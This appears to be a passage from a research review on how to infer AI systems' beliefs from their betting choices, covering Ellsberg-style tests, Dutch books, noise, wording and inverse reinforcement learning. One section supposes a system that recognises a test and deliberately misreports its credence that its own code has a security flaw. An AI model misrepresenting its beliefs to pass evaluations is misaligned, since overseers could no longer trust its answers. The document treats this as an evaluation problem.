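The design can't establish that the models are ambiguity averse, although their choices look like extreme ambiguity aversion. Because only red ever pays, an expected-utility maximiser with a credence of 0.49 in drawing red from the unknown urn would choose the known urn every time. Ellsberg's contradiction appears only if the agent also prefers the known urn when black pays. The prizes are equal too, so a model that is indifferent between the urns but always breaks ties in favour of the known one would choose it 100% of the time.

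The choices also depend on factors unrelated to the urns. Qwen3-4B chose the known urn somewhat more often when Tak and colleagues prompted it to act sad, but less often when they instead added a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activations.

Other experiments estimate how models weight probabilities that the prompt states. Tak and colleagues had models choose between gambles and sure amounts and fitted the curve

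$$w(p)=\exp\!\big[-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\big],$$

which is a straight line when both parameters are 1. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the curve was close to straight. A prompt to act afraid bent it so far that even large chances of winning got little weight. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had found no distortion for gains in GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but more distortion for losses in GPT-4 Turbo than in people.

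Newer models also mostly follow expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash took a gamble in 94% to 99.9% of trials when it had the higher expected value, and in 0.2% to 10% when it had the lower. Departures from expected value were systematic enough that prospect theory, which allows for curved probability weights and loss aversion, best fit the choices of eight of the nine models tested. Loss aversion was weak and inconsistent. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fit weighting curves of the same general kind.

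A straight curve in these experiments is evidence against the model choosing like Buchak's chooser with $r(p)=p^2$, which distorts known chances, but not against it choosing like the example agent, which uses the chances stated in the prompt as given and discounts only its own estimates. To detect that discounting, an experimenter would have to compare bets at known odds with bets on events whose probability the model must estimate itself.

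Tak and colleagues also tested four axioms of expected utility directly, including independence, and models did better with reasoning than without. But the independence questions instructed the models to maximise money, so passing them mainly shows that a model can follow this instruction. It doesn't show what the model would prefer otherwise.

### Tests built on representation theorems

Checking a few axioms can miss violations of others. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems that give the exact conditions under which a finite set of answers fits some rational agent. If a model's answers meet those conditions, no further test of the same standard can find a violation in the same data. The check also doesn't require knowing the right answers.

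Afriat's theorem gives such a check for choices from budgets. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 had average efficiency scores above 0.997, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. But each question in the experiment involved only two goods, and a high score shows that some utility function fits the choices, not that a probability does.

For that, Andrews turns to a condition by Echenique and Saito, which tests for subjective expected utility with risk aversion or neutrality. Suppose a model makes two purchases:

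| Price of a point if it rains | Price of a point if it stays dry | The model buys more points for | What this implies about the odds of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | rain | at least 3 to 2 |
| 5 | 4 | dry weather | at most 5 to 4 |

The last unit of money spent on each kind of point must be equally worthwhile at the best purchase. An extra point is worth no more if it is of the kind the model already has more of, so in the first row only a high enough probability of rain can justify buying more of the expensive rain points. The same reasoning applies to the second row. No odds satisfy both rows, so no expected-utility maximiser of this kind would make both purchases. Epstein's condition wouldn't detect the problem, because the model buys more of the cheaper points in the second purchase.

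In August 2026, Andrews wrote that there appeared to be no tests of this kind on data from language models. He also warned that subjective expected utility may be too strict a standard because it rules out ambiguity aversion, which some people might want in a system that faces real uncertainty.

Researchers have made more use of de Finetti's theorem. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next daily return and calculated the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. This profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell almost to zero when a single prompt asked about all 14 events, and it rose when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

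The models never placed these bets. If the example agent stated its credences, it would score a perfect zero, even though its choices follow a non-additive rule. If it stated its prices instead, an opponent could make 0.10 per unit staked by buying bets on and against A for 0.80 in total, even though the agent's credences are additive. So the score is little evidence of how a model chooses. Yamin and colleagues likewise found that models whose stated probabilities fitted their decisions well didn't necessarily have probabilities that were consistent with each other.

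### Whose belief is it?

All these tests assume that the answers they compare belong to one agent. A person's answers obviously do, but the agent behind a language model's answers might be the trained model, a single instance of it (the model together with the text of one conversation), or a persona that the model adopts in many conversations.

Andrews recommends assigning the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. The role itself may also affect the result. He cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which giving models roles such as "economist" made their choices from budgets substantially less consistent.

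There is also a theoretical reason to expect different credences in different contexts. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines training text by two equally common authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Each writes in their own favourite style 70% of the time and in the other's 30% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.70 in one style and 0.30 in the other. An opponent can buy a bet on the claim at 0.30 in one style and sell it back at 0.70 in the other for a sure profit, but the model's probabilities are coherent within each style. In this example it makes more sense to attribute the beliefs to the simulated authors than to the model.

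Real models needn't behave like this perfect predictor, especially after further training. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy found that a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by asking about the same claim in different formats or asking about its negation.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much credences vary between instances. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without committing to a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a related experiment, they predicted a model's decisions from its probabilities and vice versa. The predictions were usually more accurate when the decision and the probability followed the same reasoning, but they often retained some accuracy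 when the reasoning differed. Instances of one model therefore seem to have similar but not identical beliefs.

This matters for anyone who infers credences from pairwise choices, because the choices usually come from many conversations. Suppose a model's credences take one of three forms, each in a third of its conversations:

| Conversations | Credence in A | Credence in B | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
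| First third | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Final third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Every instance maximises expected utility, but two thirds of them would rather bet on A than on B, two thirds on B than on C, and two thirds on C than on A. An observer who recorded the majority choice for each pair would find a cycle and conclude that the model violates P1, although no single instance does. Starting every choice from the same piece of reasoning, as Smolin and Wilder did in part of their experiment, would reduce this problem but not remove it, since about half of the variation in their data arose after the shared reasoning.

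## What does a failed test say about an AI system's beliefs?

Suppose a system turns down a bet that gains one point if an event E happens and loses one point if it doesn't, and in a fresh conversation also turns down the same bet against E. If it valued all points equally and maximised expected utility, it would refuse both only if it thought E was exactly 50% likely, because otherwise one of the bets would have a positive expected value. Several very different kinds of agent would refuse both bets across a much wider range of beliefs about E.

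The example agent is one of them. With a credence of $p$ in E, it gives E the weight $W=0.1+0.6p$ and values the bet on E at $2W-1$. It accepts that bet only if $p$ is at least 2/3 and the bet against E only if $p$ is at most 1/3, so it refuses both when $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3. An expected-utility maximiser that counts losses double values the bet on E at $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$, so it refuses both bets over the same range.

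A choice between two gambles with the same prizes can distinguish these agents. Suppose both have a credence of 0.5 in E, and each chooses between the bet on E and a bet that wins with a known chance. The agent that counts losses double does so in both gambles, so it switches to the known-chance bet when that chance reaches 0.50. The example agent switches at 0.40. If the known chance is 0.45, the first agent bets on E and the example agent takes the known-chance bet.

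An expected-utility maximiser with a credence of 0.40 would also switch at 0.40, so an observer who doesn't know the credence needs more choices to tell the two agents apart. The observer can offer a known 49% chance as the alternative to a bet on E, and then to a bet against E. No expected-utility maximiser prefers the known chance both times, because its credences in E and its complement can't both be below one half. The example agent prefers it both times whenever its credence in E is between 0.35 and 0.65.

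Buchak's chooser with $r(p)=p^2$ also refuses both even-odds bets, as does a system that has learned in training to avoid gambling. If all four have a credence of 0.5 in E, these offers tell them apart:

| Offer | Example agent | Counts losses double | Buchak's chooser | Avoids gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds bet on E, or against it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Even-odds bet with a known 60% chance | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
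| 2 points if E happens, instead of a sure 0.9 | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Even-odds bet with a known 90% chance | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Bet on E, or a known 45% chance of the same prize | Known chance | E | E | E, if it must take one |

The observer can infer from the double refusal alone that $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3 for the first two agents and between 0.29 and 0.71 for Buchak's chooser. The refusals provide no information about the credence in E of the system that avoids gambling, because the observer can infer that credence only from choices where every option is a gamble.

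### Random variation

Suppose a system has credences of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B and maximises expected utility with some noise. If one bet is worth $d$ more than the other, the system picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. With a prize of 10 points, the bets differ by 2 and the system picks the bet on A 88% of the time. With a prize of 1 point, they differ by 0.2 and it picks the bet on A 55% of the time. An observer who asks each question once will see the ranking reverse in 46% of cases and may wrongly conclude that the system violates P4.

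*Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses how noise affects such tests when the lotteries have known chances. One well-known pair of questions offers a choice between an 80% chance of 4 and a sure 3, then between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3. If utility is linear, the riskier option is better by 0.20 in the first question but only by 0.05 in the second, so noise alone changes how often people choose it. The paper replaces the 80% chance of 4 with a lottery that gives a 20% chance of 4 and a 75% chance of 3. Both differences are now 0.05, so an expected-utility maximiser with this kind of noise should choose the riskier option equally often in both questions. If a system chooses it more often in one question than in the other, this kind of noise doesn't explain the difference.

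Tests of P4\* that change only the payoff on a third event, C, already have this property. For an expected-utility maximiser, 10 points on A is worth $10[P(A)-P(B)]$ more than 10 points on B, whatever amount both acts give on C. So the noisy system picks A 88% of the time in every version. With the same noise, the second agent, whose weights don't fit any probability function, picks A 77% of the time when C gives nothing and 38% when C gives 10.

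Changing the prizes changes the frequencies, but noise of this kind can't move them across 50%. The observer needs about 400 fresh conversations to be reasonably sure that a frequency of 55% is a real majority. If noise is the only problem, the observer can still recover a number by looking for events that the system picks equally often.

The majority choice can also reverse when the prize changes because credences vary between conversations. Suppose 60% of instances think A is more likely than B by 0.1, and 40% think B is more likely than A by 0.5. With a prize of 100 points, 60% of choices go to A. With a prize of 1 point, only 47% do, because noise affects slight preferences more than strong ones. To check for this, the observer can take several pieces of reasoning and sample many choices from each. If choices agree after each piece of reasoning but differ between pieces, each instance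 may have a single credence, but the model as a whole has only a spread of credences.

### Wording

Andrews suggests writing down the formal choice problem first and then describing it to the model in several ways. Any contradiction between the model's answers to these descriptions counts as a violation. To interpret a violation, the observer needs to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Yamin and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for stated probabilities, using their usual prompt and one that announced a scoring rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, answers differed between the two prompts about as much as they did when the usual prompt was repeated. For Llama 4 Scout, they differed substantially more between the two prompts.

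If a model's choices change with the wording, the next step is to compare two events within each wording. A model might be more reluctant to "bet" on a software patch than to "back" it, yet rank ten patches in the same order either way. In that case, the wording affects its willingness to take a risk, but the ranking is still evidence about its beliefs. Describing the known-chance lottery in the same words may cancel the effect and also give a matching probability.

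If the order of the patches also changes, the observer should keep only the comparisons that hold in every wording, which gives a partial ranking. Matching probabilities that range from 0.45 to 0.60 across wordings are not a set of priors, because there may be no single instance that considers the whole range reasonable.

The odds on offer can also influence the answer. A system may take generous odds as a hint that the event is unlikely and lower its credence. Telling it that the odds were chosen at random removes this reason, if it believes the observer.

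### A ranking that changes with the prizes

If a reversal persists after these checks, the system may have smooth ambiguity preferences, or a prize may be worth more to it in some states than in others. The observer can distinguish these explanations by offering a single prize and having the outcome of each bet determine the chance of winning it. In one version, a winning bet earns the prize for certain and a losing bet earns nothing. In the other, a losing bet still earns a 50% chance of the prize.

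An expected-utility maximiser with state-dependent utility ranks the events the same way in both versions. In every state, the consolation chance halves the gain from winning, so it can't change which bet is better.

The agent with smooth ambiguity preferences from the earlier examples can switch from preferring the bet on F to preferring the bet on E when the consolation chance is added. In units of the prize, the bets on E and F are worth 0.45 and 0.47 without that chance, and 0.742 and 0.735 with it.

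The observer can still closely estimate this agent's average credence, which is 0.5. With a consolation chance of 90%, the bet on E implies a weight of 0.498. If the system instead has state-dependent utility, the observer can't infer a credence from these bets alone and needs a proxy event or other evidence of what the prize is worth to the system in each state.

### A ranking that changes with payoffs elsewhere

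An AI system might make Ellsberg's choices on the three-colour urn. For each colour, the observer can then find the known chance of winning that the system treats as equal to a bet on that colour, and do the same for a bet against it. If the system chooses like the urn agent, these matches will show that the problem lies only with black and yellow, so the observer can still infer a credence of 1/3 in red.

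Maxmin would give black the interval from 1/4 to 5/12. Another choice tests whether any such interval is plausible. Someone draws the ball, and then a fair coin decides whether the system's ticket is for black or yellow. The ticket has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mix of colours. The urn agent should prefer this ticket to a known 30% chance, although it prefers the known chance to a bet on either colour alone.

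If the system still takes the known 30% chance, it may just be avoiding anything that involves the unknown colours, as many people did in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment. The observer then shouldn't treat the interval as a belief about black. If the system takes the ticket, a set of priors remains a reasonable explanation, but the interval is only as reliable as the assumption that the system uses maxmin. Without that assumption, the observer can keep the partial ranking that no payoff elsewhere reverses.

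### A ranking that holds only within a domain

Suppose the model with different source functions for software and weather has a credence of 0.55 that a patch will work and 0.5 that it will rain. It gives the patch a weight of 0.43 and rain a weight of 0.45, so it would choose to bet on rain.

The follow-up here is to offer a bet *against* each event. The weights of these bets are 0.37 and 0.45, so the model prefers the weather bet again, which reveals a preference for weather as a source of uncertainty.

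If each domain has enough events, the observer can use the methods already described to recover credences within each domain and then compare them. In this case, the comparison reverses the order suggested by the direct choice. If the only software question is whether the patch works, the observer learns only that the model's credence is above one half.

### What is different about AI systems

Asking people about their beliefs can change what they do afterwards. With a language model, asking each question in a separate conversation avoids this. Separate conversations should also remove most hedging, because an instance that faces only one choice has no other bet to hedge. It could still hedge, but only by guessing what choices its other copies face.

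Asking a model more questions doesn't make up for choosing them badly. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if researchers draw prizes at random from a continuous range, some expected-utility maximiser will fit the answers with probability one, whatever the subject chooses. This is because each new question brings in new prizes, and the utility function can assign those prizes whatever values fit the answers. In choices13k, a large set of human choices between lotteries, they found no violations of expected utility. When they also required utility to increase with money, 2,035 people had faced questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of them showed one. An observer who can ask a model a million questions should therefore reuse a few prizes and events in many combinations.

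It may also be unclear whether the system cares about the prizes. One check is to let it choose between 10 points if it rains and 5 points if it rains. If it doesn't reliably take the 10, its choices aren't guided by points, and we can't infer its credence in rain from its bets. If it does, it may value points or just be playing along. Playing along is good enough for measuring credences if the system bets according to its own credences.

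The system's ordinary work may supply better prizes. A coding agent that has written two patches and can submit only one is choosing between bets on which patch works. If it cares only about success, both bets have the same two prizes, success and failure.

Training can also make a test less informative. Andrews proposes penalising a model during training for violating the axioms. If a developer did this, the penalty might make the model's choices fit some probability function, and passing the same tests would be weak evidence that the model had credences to begin with. Andrews notes that coherence doesn't determine which beliefs or goals the model ends up with.

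A system that recognises a test can also choose its answers to misrepresent its credences. Suppose its credence that its own code contains a security flaw is 0.7, but it makes every choice as if it were 0.2. Its choices will satisfy P4\* and every other axiom they would satisfy if its credence really were 0.2. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent either.

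The observer may learn more by comparing the system's choices in obvious tests with its choices in ordinary work. If they imply a credence of 0.2 in one setting and 0.7 in the other, that is a reason for suspicion, but differences in wording or source could produce the same gap. A more useful comparison changes only whether the task looks like a test. Even then, an agent careful enough to pretend all the time would pass.

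### Beliefs from goals

Researchers can also give an agent goals instead of prizes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* how to recover the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that these probabilities don't change.

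Suppose a robot will push a stuck door ten times. Each push opens the door with probability $p$, and the door closes again after each success. The observer gives the robot a goal it can reach either by opening the door at most $r$ times or by opening it more than $r$ times. The robot has to commit to one of these with its first action.

If $p=0.3$, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A robot that maximises its chance of success therefore switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 3. Only values of $p$ between about 0.26 and 0.35 lead to a switch at 3. With 100 pushes, the robot would switch at 30, which narrows the range to 0.296–0.306.

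The decision rule that Richens and colleagues assume is near-maximal success. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. They don't assume Savage's axioms. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

which is about 0.07 if $p=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so this guarantee didn't apply to them, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. By contrast, an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals reveals nothing about the size of these probabilities.

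The theorem recovers the environment's actual probabilities, not the agent's credences. But Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent nearly maximises its chance of success according to its *own* model of the world, and the same procedure then recovers that model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they warn that their method may underestimate what an agent knows if the agent plans badly.

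The method works well with non-additive weights because the robot compares an event with its complement for the same prize. The example agent and Buchak's chooser would switch at the same $r$ as an expected-utility maximiser with the same credences. But so would a maxmin agent that thinks $p$ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. Its worst-case chances are 17% for "at most" and 32% for "more than" at $r=2$, and 38% and 12% at $r=3$. The observer would infer a probability of about 0.3 and not detect the range. Offering a known 50% chance of success at $r=3$ would distinguish the two, since the maxmin agent would take it and an expected-utility maximiser with $p=0.3$ would not.

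*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe and to agents that randomise, provided $\delta$ is below one half. At $\delta=1/2$, an agent that tosses a coin between the two routes would count as competent without knowing anything about the door, because it succeeds half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible chance. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the assumption that an agent is equally good at everything. It uses goals whose best chance of success depends on only one transition, such as the door opening, so the observer can test the robot on doors without assuming that it is also good at stairs.

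### Caution, taste or error

Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers an agent's goals or costs from its behaviour in a known environment. Most methods assume that the agent minimises expected cost. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume instead that it minimises the worst-case expected cost over a set of probability distributions. This is maxmin with utility linear in cost, and they cite Ellsberg's urns as one reason for it. In a driving simulator, ten people followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. With about a minute of data from each driver, the method predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did.

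The set of probabilities inferred from a driver's choices may not describe what the driver believes. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the car ahead will brake hard, and judges each option by the average of the worst fifth of its outcomes. If braking is the bad outcome, it makes up half of that fifth, so the driver gives it a weight of 0.5. Someone who considers every probability from 0 to 0.5 possible, and judges each option by the probability that makes it look worst, would drive exactly the same way.

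Other methods explain departures from risk-neutral or optimal behaviour differently. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) represents the agent's attitude to risk by a utility function. Behaviour only partly identifies that function, though observing the agent in several environments helps. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) estimates risk preferences using value functions whose shapes come from behavioural models. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) assumes that people act almost optimally given their possibly false beliefs about what their actions do, and infers those beliefs.

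A driver who keeps a long way back might therefore have a wide set of priors, a strong dislike of large losses, or a mistaken belief about the brakes. Each method can only fit the kind of explanation it allows, so a good fit doesn't show that the explanation is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the related question of whether a slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a badly wrong conclusion about goals.

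### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

We can't avoid this by assuming no decision rule and inferring one from the data. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. In its model, behaviour results from a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The model assumes that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent would do in every state.

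Any reward function fits the agent's behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. A reward for doing exactly what the agent does also fits, if the planner greedily maximises it. We can also reverse both the reward and the planner, and the same behaviour then comes from an agent that has the opposite goals and always acts against them. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily show which pair is correct.

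Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these degenerate explanations either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reasonable choice of programming language, they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that sensible explanations of human behaviour are more complex than the degenerate ones, because sensible explanations have to describe all our biases. This seems plausible for people, but an AI system might have simpler biases.

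The result is about rewards, but the same argument applies to credences. Suppose one system has a credence of 0.8 in rain and acts on its credences, while another has a credence of 0.2 and acts on one minus its credences. Both make the same bets on and against rain. The second system seems absurd only because we expect agents to act on what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and think that people must share many of them because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

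Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal and assuming that the agent is good at reaching it. An observer who uses bets has to make a similar assumption, that the system prefers the better prize and makes a reasonable attempt to get it. No further bet can establish this without relying on the same assumption. The observer has to support it with other evidence, such as what the developers rewarded during training or what the system does when success has consequences outside the test.
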